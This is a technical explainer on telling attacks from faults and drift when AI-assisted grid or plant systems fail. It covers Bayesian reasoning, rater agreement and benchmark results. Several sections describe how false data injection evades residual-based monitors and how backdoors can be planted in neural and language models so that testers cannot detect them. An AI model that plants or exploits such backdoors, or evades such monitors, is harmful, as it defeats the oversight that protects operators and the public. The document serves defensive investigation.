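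Finally, the utility records what would reopen the case, such as data recovered from the meter's memory, a supplier's notice of a software flaw, a similar failure at another substation, or the discovery that a clock was wrong. If the label changes, the utility should keep the old one and its date alongside the new one, because investigators of real outages have had to withdraw confident first explanations.

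### Bayes' rule and the base rate

The numbers for those grades can come from Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence in a case with how common each cause was to begin with. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds of attack before × P(evidence if attack) ÷ P(evidence if not attack)

The last two terms form the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 1 in 100 comparable failures is an attack, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 99. The investigator finds a remote login at an odd hour, which is 20 times as likely if there was an attack as if there wasn't. The new odds are 20 to 99, and the probability of an attack is 20 ÷ 119, or about 17%.

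The figure is lower than many people expect because attacks are rare. Among 10,000 comparable failures, 100 are attacks and 9,900 are not. If odd logins occur in 60% of the attacks and 3% of the other failures, they will appear in 60 attacks and 297 other failures. Attacks therefore make up about 17% of the failures with an odd login, and most of those logins come from engineers working late.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common attacks are among comparable failures:

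| Base rate of attacks | Probability if the evidence is 20 times likelier under attack | Probability if it is 200 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 67% |
| 1 in 20 | 51% | 91% |

A utility can't take its base rate from public databases. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 51% of reported incidents as intentional, but the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. An investigator who started from 51% would calculate a 95% probability of attack from the same odd login. Federal guidance has been little help either. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that a 2024 template for assessing AI risks in each sector did not fully address how likely a risk was to occur. The best source is usually the utility's own record of comparable failures, even if it is short.

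"Not attack" also combines two different causes, accidental and operational. Suppose that of 100 comparable failures, 1 is adversarial, 60 are accidental and 39 are operational, and that stored readings disagree with the meter in 90% of adversarial failures, 30% of accidental ones and 1% of operational ones. We would then expect 0.9, 18 and 0.39 failures with a disagreement. Dividing each number by their total gives a probability of 5% for an attack, 93% for an accident and 2% for an operational cause. The disagreement nearly rules out an operational cause but does little to distinguish an attack from an accident.

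Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but only if it adds something new. Suppose an investigator finds a night-time login and an edit to the historian. If engineers who log in at night usually do so to correct readings, an edit is likely after such a login even without an intruder. The investigator should then use a much smaller ratio for the edit than if it were independent of the login.

Missing evidence counts only if the system would have recorded it. Suppose the audit log was on and shows no edits. If this happens in 10% of attacks, because some intruders erase their tracks, and in 95% of other failures, the ratio is about 0.1, and the probability of an attack falls from 17% to about 2%. If the log was off, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17%. The ratio is also 1 when an attack and a fault leave identical data, which researchers have proved can happen.

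The likelihoods are often the weakest part of the calculation. Few utilities have enough confirmed attacks to know how often an attack leaves a given trace, and researchers who built a similar model for a floodgate had to ask experts for the numbers. Investigators should try a range of values and choose a definite label only if most of them lead to it.

### Three cases on the border

Drift is a gradual change in the world that makes a model's learned patterns wrong. Suppose households near substation B buy air conditioners, and the forecast falls 1 MW short in May, 3 MW in June and 6 MW in July, but nobody compares it with the actual load. The record should list the change in demand as an accidental cause. It should also list the lack of checking as an operational cause, but only if the utility could reasonably have been expected to check before the failure because its procedures, the supplier's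 instructions or ordinary industry practice called for a monthly comparison.

Without that rule, almost every accident would be classified as operational in hindsight, because someone could always have looked. The rule includes suppliers' instructions and industry practice so that a utility cannot avoid the operational label by having no procedures of its own.

Poor data can look much like poisoned data, which someone has deliberately altered to make a model learn something false. For example, if a meter can't record more than 50 MW, every higher peak enters the training data as 50, and the model learns never to forecast more. The errors fall in the same hours an attacker would choose, so their pattern is poor evidence of intent. Better evidence would be a change made by an account with no reason to touch the file, or a file that no longer matches its saved checksum (a short code calculated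 from its contents). If the meter's manual gives 50 MW as its limit and the readings stored in the meter also stop there, the cause is accidental. If the utility bought the data and can't trace where the rows came from, the label should be "undetermined: adversarial or accidental".

In the last case, staff leave a default password on a supplier's account, and an intruder uses it to falsify the load readings. The cause is adversarial because someone deliberately exploited the weakness, and also operational because the attack depended on the default password. The record should list both, since blocking this intruder without changing how staff set up accounts would leave the system open to another. But an intruder's presence alone doesn't make a failure adversarial. If the logs show that the intruder only read files, and a bad setting caused the forecast to fail, the cause is operational and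 the break-in is a separate incident.

When the utility counts its failures, a failure with two causes should go into a combined category, such as "adversarial and operational", because putting it in both single categories would count it twice.

### Do different people choose the same label?

Researchers test a classification scheme by having two people code the same incidents separately. The raw percentage of matching labels can mislead, so they often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

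κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement is important for utilities because attacks are rare. Suppose two analysts each label 90 of 100 failures accidental and 10 adversarial, and their labels match in 80 cases. Chance alone would produce matches in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), so kappa is about −0.11. Both analysts must have labeled all 80 matching cases accidental, so they did not agree on a single attack.

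Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children and measured agreement between raters on 150 of them. Agreement on how each system failed was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha. By the usual convention, that is just high enough to support tentative conclusions, and firm ones require a value above 0.80. Agreement was lowest on a few distinctions, including the one between improper and malicious use, which is similar to the distinction between operational and adversarial causes.

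Engineers did much better in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 failures in a working AI service. They refined a rulebook on a pilot sample, then relabelled 31 incidents and matched the original labels about 90% of the time (kappa 0.89). Good rules probably helped, but so did the categories. These were infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations, so nobody had to decide whether a failure was an attack.

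*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement between two coders (kappa = 1.00) on 20 incidents. The sample is too small to prove much, since coders who agree on 86% of incidents would still match on all 20 about 5% of the time. The second coder also had a disclosed connection to the research.

None of these studies used utility failures, and high agreement doesn't mean the labels are correct, because two people who read the same mistaken report can make the same mistake. A utility can still learn from the test with little effort by having two employees label each serious failure separately before they discuss it. If they keep disagreeing about unmonitored drift, the rule for drift needs rewriting.

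A language model could provide another assessment of the cause. In a pilot reported in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts each coded the same 10 incidents, then agreed on final labels. On questions of cause, all eight models tested matched the final labels more often than the experts had initially agreed with each other. Ten incidents is again a small sample, and the labels came from written reports, with no logs to check them against.

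### Acting before the cause is known

One objection to labeling a cause "undetermined" is that it delays the response. A utility can't wait for a definite classification if an intruder may still be inside the network.

A utility can act before it has determined the cause of a failure, because the decision to act and the recorded cause need different amounts of evidence. Suppose that suspending a supplier's remote access for a week costs $5,000 and would prevent a further $500,000 of damage if there is an intruder. Suspending access is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 1%. Rebuilding every server for $200,000 to prevent the same damage would require a probability above 40%, and higher still once remote access is suspended, because there would be less damage left to prevent. If the probability of an attack is 17%, the utility should suspend access immediately, hold off on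 the rebuild, and leave the cause recorded as "undetermined".

Some precautions make sense whatever the cause. Operators can stop using the model's recommendations for substation B and read the load directly from the meter, which helps whether the problem is an intruder, a dead link or a bad setting. Li and colleagues' worst-case assumption is also appropriate when choosing precautions.

The objection is right that staff may treat an undetermined case as finished, so each such case needs a named owner and a review date. European reporting rules already allow for a cause that becomes clear later. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act sets a two-day deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but that under the European Commission's template the first report need only give the likely cause, with the root cause left to the final report.

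## Mathematical limits on telling an attack from a fault

Bayes' rule can't separate an attack from a fault that leaves identical evidence. Researchers have proved that such cases exist, both in the measurements that feed a utility's software and in the AI models a utility might buy.

### State estimation and the residual test

A control room can't measure everything it needs to know about a grid, and its meters never agree perfectly. Software therefore combines the readings into one best estimate, a process called state estimation. In its simplest form, the relationship between readings and grid is:

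z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the state (the unknown quantities that describe the grid), and e is the measurement error. The matrix H gives what each meter should read for any state. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the length of the residual exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data.

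Suppose three sensors all measure the same quantity, whose true value is 10. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of their readings. If each sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold of 0.49 gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residual | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.14 |
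| One sensor reads 3 too high | 13.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 11.0 | 2.1, −1.1, −1.0 | 2.57 |
| All three read 3 too high | 13.1, 12.9, 13.0 | 13.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.14 |

The test catches the single bad sensor and misses the shared error. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general version. Suppose that an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. If a = Hc for some c, the estimate moves by exactly c, and the new residual is:

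(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is unchanged. In the example, c is 3 and Hc adds 3 to every sensor reading. The test only checks whether the readings are consistent with one another under the model, and the altered readings are consistent.

The same readings could occur without an attacker. A technician might have calibrated all three sensors against one reference instrument that was off by 3, which would again give 13.1, 12.9 and 13.0. The readings would also be the same if nothing was wrong and the true value had risen to 13. Engineers already knew that accidental errors could escape the test. Liu and colleagues cite work from 1989 on undetectable errors in the recorded topology of a grid (which lines connect to which).

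An accident is less likely to produce such a match on a real grid, because meters measure different quantities and a shift of the form Hc changes each reading by a different amount. On a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that changing one estimate to a chosen value usually required altering 10 of them. A fault would have to affect the same 10 meters in the right proportions. If another record shows that the readings were false, such a close fit is evidence of intent.

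Attackers also face difficulties. They need to know the grid's current configuration, which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and they need to alter readings from meters that are often behind locked gates. Experienced operators may also notice something odd.

The 2011 proof uses a linear approximation of power flow that becomes inaccurate on large systems, but a more realistic model does not remove the problem. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) replaces Hx with a nonlinear function h(x) and similarly finds that the size of the residual can't reliably separate normal data from false readings that stay close to values the model allows. Small errors can go undetected even when they don't fit the model because, as *On Redundant Observability* (2018) points out, no one can tell a small enough error from noise. In the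 three-sensor example, an extra 0.1 on one sensor would rarely stand out.

### Detecting a problem and identifying its location

Suppose the three sensors read 13.1, 12.9 and 10.0. The residual has a length of 2.45, so the software raises an alarm. But the first two sensors may be reading about 3 too high, or the third may be reading about 3 too low. A majority vote would identify the third sensor as faulty, which would be a mistake if the other two shared a faulty reference instrument.

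*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) defines the two difficulties exactly for systems that change over time. Let y(x, u, t) be the measurements at time t when the system starts in state x and a disturbance u acts on it. Let K be the set of components that the attacker affects.

- An attack is undetectable if y(x₁, u_K, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times for some starting states x₁ and x₂. In words, the system could have produced the same measurements in normal operation.
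- An attack is unidentifiable if y(x₁, u_K, t) = y(x₂, u_R, t) at all times, where R is a different set of components and no larger than K. A disturbance somewhere else could have produced the same measurements.

Adding 3 to all three sensors is therefore undetectable. Adding 3 to the first two is detectable but unidentifiable, because subtracting 3 from the third would look the same if the true value were 13. Pasqualetti and colleagues also proved that an unidentifiable attack on k components exists exactly when an undetectable attack on at most 2k components exists. In the example, an undetectable attack must change all three sensors, so an investigator who knows that only one sensor is wrong can always find it (leaving noise aside), but can't always find the wrong sensors if there may be two.

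A static monitor, such as the residual test, checks each moment's readings separately, so it misses every attack that changes the physical system without touching the measurements. A dynamic monitor also checks whether successive readings are physically possible. For example, a water tank with a small outlet can't lose half its contents in a second. To evade this monitor, an attack has to fit the system's behaviour at every instant, which is much harder. A monitor can also send its own test signals into the system. This exposes an attacker who replays old recordings, but Pasqualetti and colleagues showed that it gives no advantage against the worst possible attack.

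These results assume a linear system whose properties don't change over time, and a dynamic monitor with an exact model of it. They also assume that the attacker knows the model and the full state at every moment, and has unlimited computing power. Few real intruders come close to that much knowledge or computing power. But the basic definitions leave out measurement noise, which makes attacks easier to hide.

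A more basic limit on classifying causes is that the equations use the same term, u, for an attack and a genuine failure. "Identify" here means finding which components are affected. A footnote in *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) calls genuine failures "a subcase of intentional cyber-physical attacks". If a water network lost five litres a second at one junction, a cracked pipe and a theft would enter the equations as the same number. Even a monitor that detected and exactly located every loss could not distinguish the two.

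*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) proposes treating stealth as evidence of an attack. Some attacks stay hidden from the controller by following the dynamics of the plant, which an ordinary fault usually doesn't do. The proposed detector looks for this behaviour in data from the whole control loop, because the controller's own data aren't enough. This approach is sensible for sophisticated attacks but less useful for a crude attack that imitates a broken sensor. A fault can also be well hidden, as the shared calibration error shows.

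### Hidden backdoors in a model

Even if the data is sound, the model may be the problem. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key control a model's output by slightly changing its input. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. For instance, the supplier of the fictional utility's forecasting model might have built it to forecast 48 MW for substation B whenever the last decimal places of the load readings formed a certain pattern.

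Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, meaning one whose running time doesn't grow too fast with the size of the model. Their result depends on how much of the model the tester can see.

If a tester can only enter inputs and look at outputs, any model can contain a backdoor that the tester is very unlikely to find. The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature and, if it is, gives the attacker's chosen output. A tester without the key has almost no chance of finding a valid signature. The result assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction does not hide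 the signature check from someone who can read the model's internal workings, so a full inspection might find it.

Goldwasser and colleagues then considered a tester who has everything, including the model's weights (its learned numbers) and training data. They proved the result in this setting for two simple kinds of neural network, each with one hidden layer. The first uses cosine functions with random settings, and the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. The second uses a common unit called a ReLU, and the proof assumes that a certain kind of faint pattern in random data is hard to find. In both cases, the trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. These assumptions are all standard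 in cryptography but unproved.

A clean inspection therefore does little to rule out a backdoor of this kind. It doesn't make one more likely either, and a bad forecast could still have any of the ordinary causes. A captured input may be much more informative. In the cosine network, the attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the key to the input, so an investigator who recovered both the original and altered inputs could find the key by subtracting the original from the altered version.

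Later work has extended these results to more kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester who has the model's weights, and that observers can't copy after seeing them used. The proof also assumes that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. It applies only where honest trainers scramble their models, a practice that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider far from practical.

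Bogdanov and colleagues' own result covers deep networks, and even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester detect the backdoor. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which in a maintenance model could make a failing bearing look healthy. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the data, its later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. A utility's model may well not meet these conditions.

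Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the cosine network of 2022 that lets someone without the key find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's do. An investigator who finds such an input therefore can't conclude that whoever made it had the key.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for one common type of attack, in which the attacker plants the backdoor only through the labels on training examples. An investigator who has the full model, and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule that sets the backdoor off. This is possible because the attacker's training procedure learned the rule from examples, and the investigator can run the same procedure. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theory. An analysis after an incident could supply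 the examples, though a utility that has had one strange outage may have only one. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a backdoor's rule from detecting that a backdoor exists.

A utility can sometimes repair a model without learning whether an attack or a fault caused the failure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that some backdoors can be removed without being detected. Their method queries the model on carefully chosen random inputs and combines the answers. It works only if the correct answers follow certain mathematical forms, such as a nearly linear relationship. To determine the cause, an investigator still needs the copy of the original model saved at the start.

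### Evidence from outside the measurements

These proofs show that some attacks and faults cannot be distinguished from a fixed body of evidence, such as one set of readings or one model's weights. They do not estimate how many real failures are like that. Many are probably easier to investigate. For example, a large change in one sensor's readings leaves a large residual whether an intruder or a fault caused it, so the investigator at least knows where to look.

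Additional records can separate causes that the measurements can't. Here is what they might show for the three sensors that read 3 too high:

| Record | An intruder changed the stored readings | The sensors shared a bad calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Separately calibrated fourth sensor | Reads about 10 | Reads about 10 |
| Signatures that the sensors attach to their readings | Don't match the stored values | Match |
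| Calibration records | Three sound calibrations | One reference instrument used for all three |
| Access logs | An unexplained login or edit | Ordinary activity |

The fourth sensor shows that the other readings are wrong, but not why. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a basic set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect the attacks Liu and colleagues described. In the example, protecting one sensor is enough, since an attacker could then shift only the other two. But a sensor protected from tampering could still have the same bad calibration as the others, so it also needs its own reference instrument.

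Signed readings help more in telling the causes apart, because altering a reading after the sensor has signed it breaks the signature. If a wrong reading has a valid signature, the investigator should look at the sensor, its calibration and the people who could reach it. The cause could still be an attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that authentication and similar security methods don't work against insiders with authorised access or someone who interferes with the physical process directly.

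An investigator can also compare copies of the same value, as with the generator's vibration readings, although a mismatch alone doesn't show intent. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to software that manages small energy sources such as rooftop solar panels. It compares the value at the device with the values in the network message and the application's log. In one case, the device had about 1.16 million, while the message and the log both had about 1.43 million, and the method correctly diagnosed false data. In another, all three copies agreed on an abnormal value, and the method correctly diagnosed a fault.

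In a third case, the method wrongly diagnosed an attack. The equipment was faulty, but an attacker had also made a small change to the network message. Under the classification rules given earlier, the failure would be accidental and the tampering a separate incident. Ahsan and colleagues tested only five cases, and already knew their causes, so the results illustrate the reasoning but don't show how often it would succeed.

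For a model from a supplier, the most useful evidence is a provenance record of who trained it and with what data, code and random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) explain that a supplier could prove it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data and still have planted a backdoor through the random numbers. They suggest that the customer could provide the numbers, or that several parties could generate them together. This works best when the supplier only provides computing power, and is much harder when the supplier also designs the training. In either case, the utility has to arrange it before training starts. A list of random numbers that the supplier hands over after an outage is weak evidence, because tampered numbers also look random.

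## Laboratory and simulator experiments

Mathematical proofs show that some attacks and faults look identical, but they don't show how often software will confuse the ones that differ. Researchers can measure that rate by causing the failures themselves, on a test rig or in a simulation, and checking whether the software identifies the right cause. Similar experiments can show how accurate a forecast is during a winter storm, or whether people will accept bad advice.

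### The Mississippi State and Oak Ridge datasets

In *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination* (2014), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Mississippi State University studied whether software could help operators tell a cyber-attack from other disturbances. Their test rig imitated a small transmission network with two generators, two lines and four relays. Its public data contain 78,377 rows of electrical measurements and computer logs. *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Online Learning Algorithms* (2019) counts 37 staged scenarios: 28 attacks, 8 natural disturbances and 1 of normal operation.

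Researchers usually score the software with a measure called macro-F1. Precision, P, is the share of the software's "attack" labels that are right. Recall, R, is the share of real attacks that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1. With only two classes, "attack" and "natural", random guessing scores about 0.50 on these data, and always answering "attack" scores about 0.42.

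*Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports a score of 0.92 using about 27 electrical measurements and no logs. The researchers pooled all the rows and randomly set aside 15% for testing. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, found a serious flaw in such random splits. The rows come from 15 files, and neighbouring rows in a file are often almost the same, so after a random split, 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training data.

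One of the researchers' own models scored 0.905 on a random split but only 0.594 when they kept whole files out of training. Most of the drop came from natural events that the model labelled as attacks. In a control room, these errors would mean calling out the security team for ordinary short circuits.

Even 0.594 may overstate the model's performance, because every file contains at least 36 of the 37 scenarios and the training data therefore included nearly every type of event. *Stop Early, Stay Simple* (Rashid, Hira and colleagues, 2026) used the same data for a harder task, distinguishing three kinds of attack, normal operation and physical faults. None of the methods it tested scored above 0.45 on held-out files. One likely reason is that the data-injection attacks are designed to imitate real faults.

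The same researchers did much better with data from a digital substation at TU Delft in the Netherlands. The data cover 79 recorded runs in six classes, including normal operation, physical faults and several kinds of attack. Their best method scored 0.928 on runs that were not used to train it. It analysed network traffic first, and used electrical measurements or records of computer activity only if the classification was still uncertain. A model that used network traffic alone scored 0.867. The dataset is small, with few examples of the rarer classes, and the software only had to choose among types of event it had been trained on.

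Network traffic is useful evidence of an attack only if the attack disturbs it. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested this on real control-system traffic in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*. Their detectors found 87% to 98% of the attacks that changed the pattern of messages, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values inside them. An attack that lowers the load readings for substation B would probably be of the second kind.

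*ics data sets*, a page by the makers of the Mississippi State data, warns about their older gas-pipeline and water-tank datasets. It explains that some attacks took place at one gas pressure and normal operation at another, so software could "detect" an attack just by reading the pressure. The makers later released a gas-pipeline dataset with more randomness.

### New sites and unfamiliar events

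A utility would use this kind of software on equipment and events absent from the training data. Four experiments from late 2026 show how much that can matter.

Hoque and colleagues cut recordings of electrical measurements and network traffic into 1,529 half-second windows. They recorded each type of event in a separate session, so their software may have learned to recognise the session instead of the attack. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) combines eight hours of real water-quality data with a simulated pipe network and artificial attacks and faults.

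The other two are entirely simulated. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a water network with 388 junctions. The software had to classify the cause of six hours of odd readings as an attack, a physical fault, a harmless change in operation or a faulty sensor. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) used four oil wells with 15 instruments.

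| Experiment | Macro-F1 in the easier test | What the harder test changed | Macro-F1 in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoque and colleagues | 0.96 | Test data came later than training data | 0.88 |
| *AquaSense-ICS* | 0.976 | Test data came later than training data | 0.341 |
| Mu and colleagues | 0.91 | New kinds of attack, fault and harmless change | 0.69 |
| Aljumaily and colleagues | 0.82 | New site | 0.15 |

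The experiments use different classes, so it makes sense to compare the two scores in a row but not the scores of different experiments.

The average of 0.69 for the water network includes some complete failures. The classifier was trained on burst pipes but not on worn pumps, and it mistook the worn pumps for attacks. Mu and colleagues also report a larger fall, to about 0.24, when they removed bursts from the training data and then tested the classifier on them. That figure is less informative than it looks because bursts were the only physical fault in the training data. Without them, the classifier had no examples of a fault and could not have recognised one.

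At the new oilfield site, the software labelled every alarm an attack. Aljumaily and colleagues then refitted its model of normal behaviour to 60 three-day records of normal operation at that site, and the score rose to 0.83. This is encouraging for utilities, which have plenty of records of normal operation but hardly any of attacks. However, the simulated sites all followed the same kinds of equations, and the researchers expect that real sites won't.

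The oilfield experiment also supports leaving the cause undetermined early on. The software typically detected an attack within two hours but identified the right cause at that point in only 42% of cases. Six hours later, it was right in 73%. It did far worse against a simulated attacker who knew how the plant model worked, detecting 45% of those attacks and identifying only 2% as attacks.

New types of attack were just as difficult in *AquaSense-ICS*. When the researchers left an attack type out of training, no model scored better on it than a program that always gave the same answer.

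### Storms, holidays and faulty sensors

Researchers can test a forecasting model on a past winter storm by training it on earlier data and comparing its forecasts with what happened. Errors are small in ordinary conditions. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) reports an average error of 1.41% for one model on the Texas grid in 2024 and 2025.

Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021, was a much harder test. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) examined forecasts that gave a range meant to contain actual demand 90% of the time. During the storm, the range from a conventional neural network contained it only 58.3% of the time, compared with 88.9% for a model designed to represent its own uncertainty. At the fictional substation B, the cautious upper estimate of 62 MW would offer little protection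 if it came from a conventional network like this one. However, Uri was a single event, however many hours of data it produced, and the better model could still do badly in a different storm.

Demand is harder to forecast for small groups of customers than for a whole state. *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025) tested a model on one community of households that share energy. The model's error was around 10% on most days from October to mid-December but reached 36.6% on one day over Christmas, when it overestimated demand from noon to midnight. An overestimate could lead an operator to refuse a safe transfer and cancel maintenance, though it wouldn't overload a transformer.

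Some changes in demand last much longer than a storm. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026) notes that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted demand patterns, which caused trouble for models trained on earlier data. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) forecasts French demand during the 2022–2023 energy crisis with a model that keeps updating as new data arrive. Continual updating is sensible for a shift that lasts months, but it may not work in an emergency. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) warns that extreme events provide few useful examples to learn from, that the correct values may arrive late, and that rapid updates can make a model unstable.

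Researchers can test sensor faults more directly by altering the data. Rashid and colleagues replaced the first source that their substation software read with zeros, roughly as if the source had gone dead. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.40. With heavy random noise instead, it fell to 0.66. (This was a different model from the one that scored 0.928.)

The type of sensor fault also affects how often the software diagnoses it correctly. In the oilfield simulation, the software gave the right cause for every stuck sensor but for only 48% of drifting ones, even though the researchers counted only periods when the error was large enough to notice. The vibration sensor on the fictional generator drifted until it read too low, so its fault is the kind that is harder to diagnose.

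*Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (2025) added noise and constant errors to up to 6% of the measurements to imitate either false data injection or broken sensors. A utility can use a test like this to see how accurate a voltage estimate remains when some of the data is bad. It can't use the test to determine the cause of the bad data, because the same altered readings represent both causes.

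### Language models on grid and plant tasks

Language models make fewer numerical mistakes when another program does the calculation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes four case studies. In the two on electric-vehicle charging and power flow, agents called a conventional solver and left its numbers unchanged in every case tested, whereas language models working alone were unreliable. In the third, an agent that tried to repair faulty grid models left some problems unsolved but reported this instead of inventing a fix. In the fourth, on wind forecasting, there was no trusted solver to call, and no combination of model and prompt was consistently best.

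An assistant can also find the right information and still reach the wrong answer. *PowerBench* (2026) tested several leading models on retrieving and analysing data about power equipment. They did reasonably well on tasks involving one device but struggled with tasks involving several. Many of the failures came after the model had retrieved the evidence it needed. A utility that checks only whether its alarm assistant found the right manual would miss these errors.

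*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer engineering jobs. Agents had to find which equipment failures would cause the most trouble on a grid and propose remedies, using a limited number of checks. A hidden program then redid the calculations to test whether the proposals were physically valid. Some of the differences between agents had little to do with electrical engineering. For example, some agents repeated checks they had already made or failed to submit a report.

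*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) evaluates three agents on 41 families of small tasks. It found that cheaper and locally run models still made substantial errors, which matters for control rooms that want to run the model on site. It also found that when every agent fails a task, the task or its scoring may be at fault. A utility writing its own tests should check both before rejecting a product.

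Mu and colleagues gave seven language models the same evidence that the classifier received on the water-network task. The two best scored between 0.64 and 0.72 without training on labelled events. They typically took 30 to 46 seconds per decision, so the researchers tried using a faster model to screen out harmless cases if a set of hand-written rules agreed.

The screen saved about a third of the slower model's work without lowering its overall score. But on a set of events chosen to resemble other causes, 21 of the 76 cases the screen passed as harmless were attacks. The score hardly changed because the slower model would have missed many of those attacks anyway, so a stable score is weak evidence that the screen is safe.

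All these results are for specific model versions. Mu and colleagues point out that a cloud model's supplier can change it without notice. A utility should therefore rerun its tests after each update.

### Manipulated inputs compared with ordinary noise

A small, carefully chosen change to a model's input can do more damage than a random change of the same size. Researchers need to measure both, because if random noise does just as much harm, the model is fragile and a utility should expect accidents to cause the same failures as attacks.

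Hoque and colleagues deliberately manipulated their detector's inputs, which lowered its score from 0.96 to 0.67. A stronger manipulation lowered it to 0.34. They describe these changes as infeasible on a real grid because they altered the inputs directly, without respecting the grid's physical constraints. On a simulated grid, they found the same pattern of weakness with changes that did respect those constraints. Training the detector on manipulated examples restored some of the lost performance.

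The result of an attack can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Islam and Shihavuddin tested an experimental detector that scored 0.56, only a little above chance. Inputs designed to fool a different model lowered the score to 0.52, while inputs designed for the detector itself lowered it to 0.01, meaning that nearly all its answers were wrong. A test using only the first kind of input might have suggested that the detector was robust.

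Random noise also changed some of the detectors' answers with smaller alterations to the readings than an automated search had indicated were necessary. The search had made those detectors look safer than they were. On the simulated grids, the ordinary bad-data test flagged every altered set of readings that broke the laws of power flow, including those altered by random noise. A utility that already runs this test has some protection against such readings, but not against readings altered to fit the grid model.

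The size of a forecast error does not fully measure the harm it can cause. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) studied factories that schedule their electricity use around price forecasts. Two kinds of manipulation changed the forecasts significantly, and both aimed to cause bad scheduling decisions. One kept the forecast closer to the original by the usual measures of error, so an alarm that reacts only to large errors could miss it.

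Controllers need a different measurement because they can recover from a disturbance. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested an agent that relieves overloaded lines in a grid simulator while a second program disturbed its inputs. The researchers tracked how far the agent's performance fell and how it recovered. At some moments the disturbed agent did better than the undisturbed one, so a single reading taken during a disturbance could mislead.

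### How often people accept wrong advice

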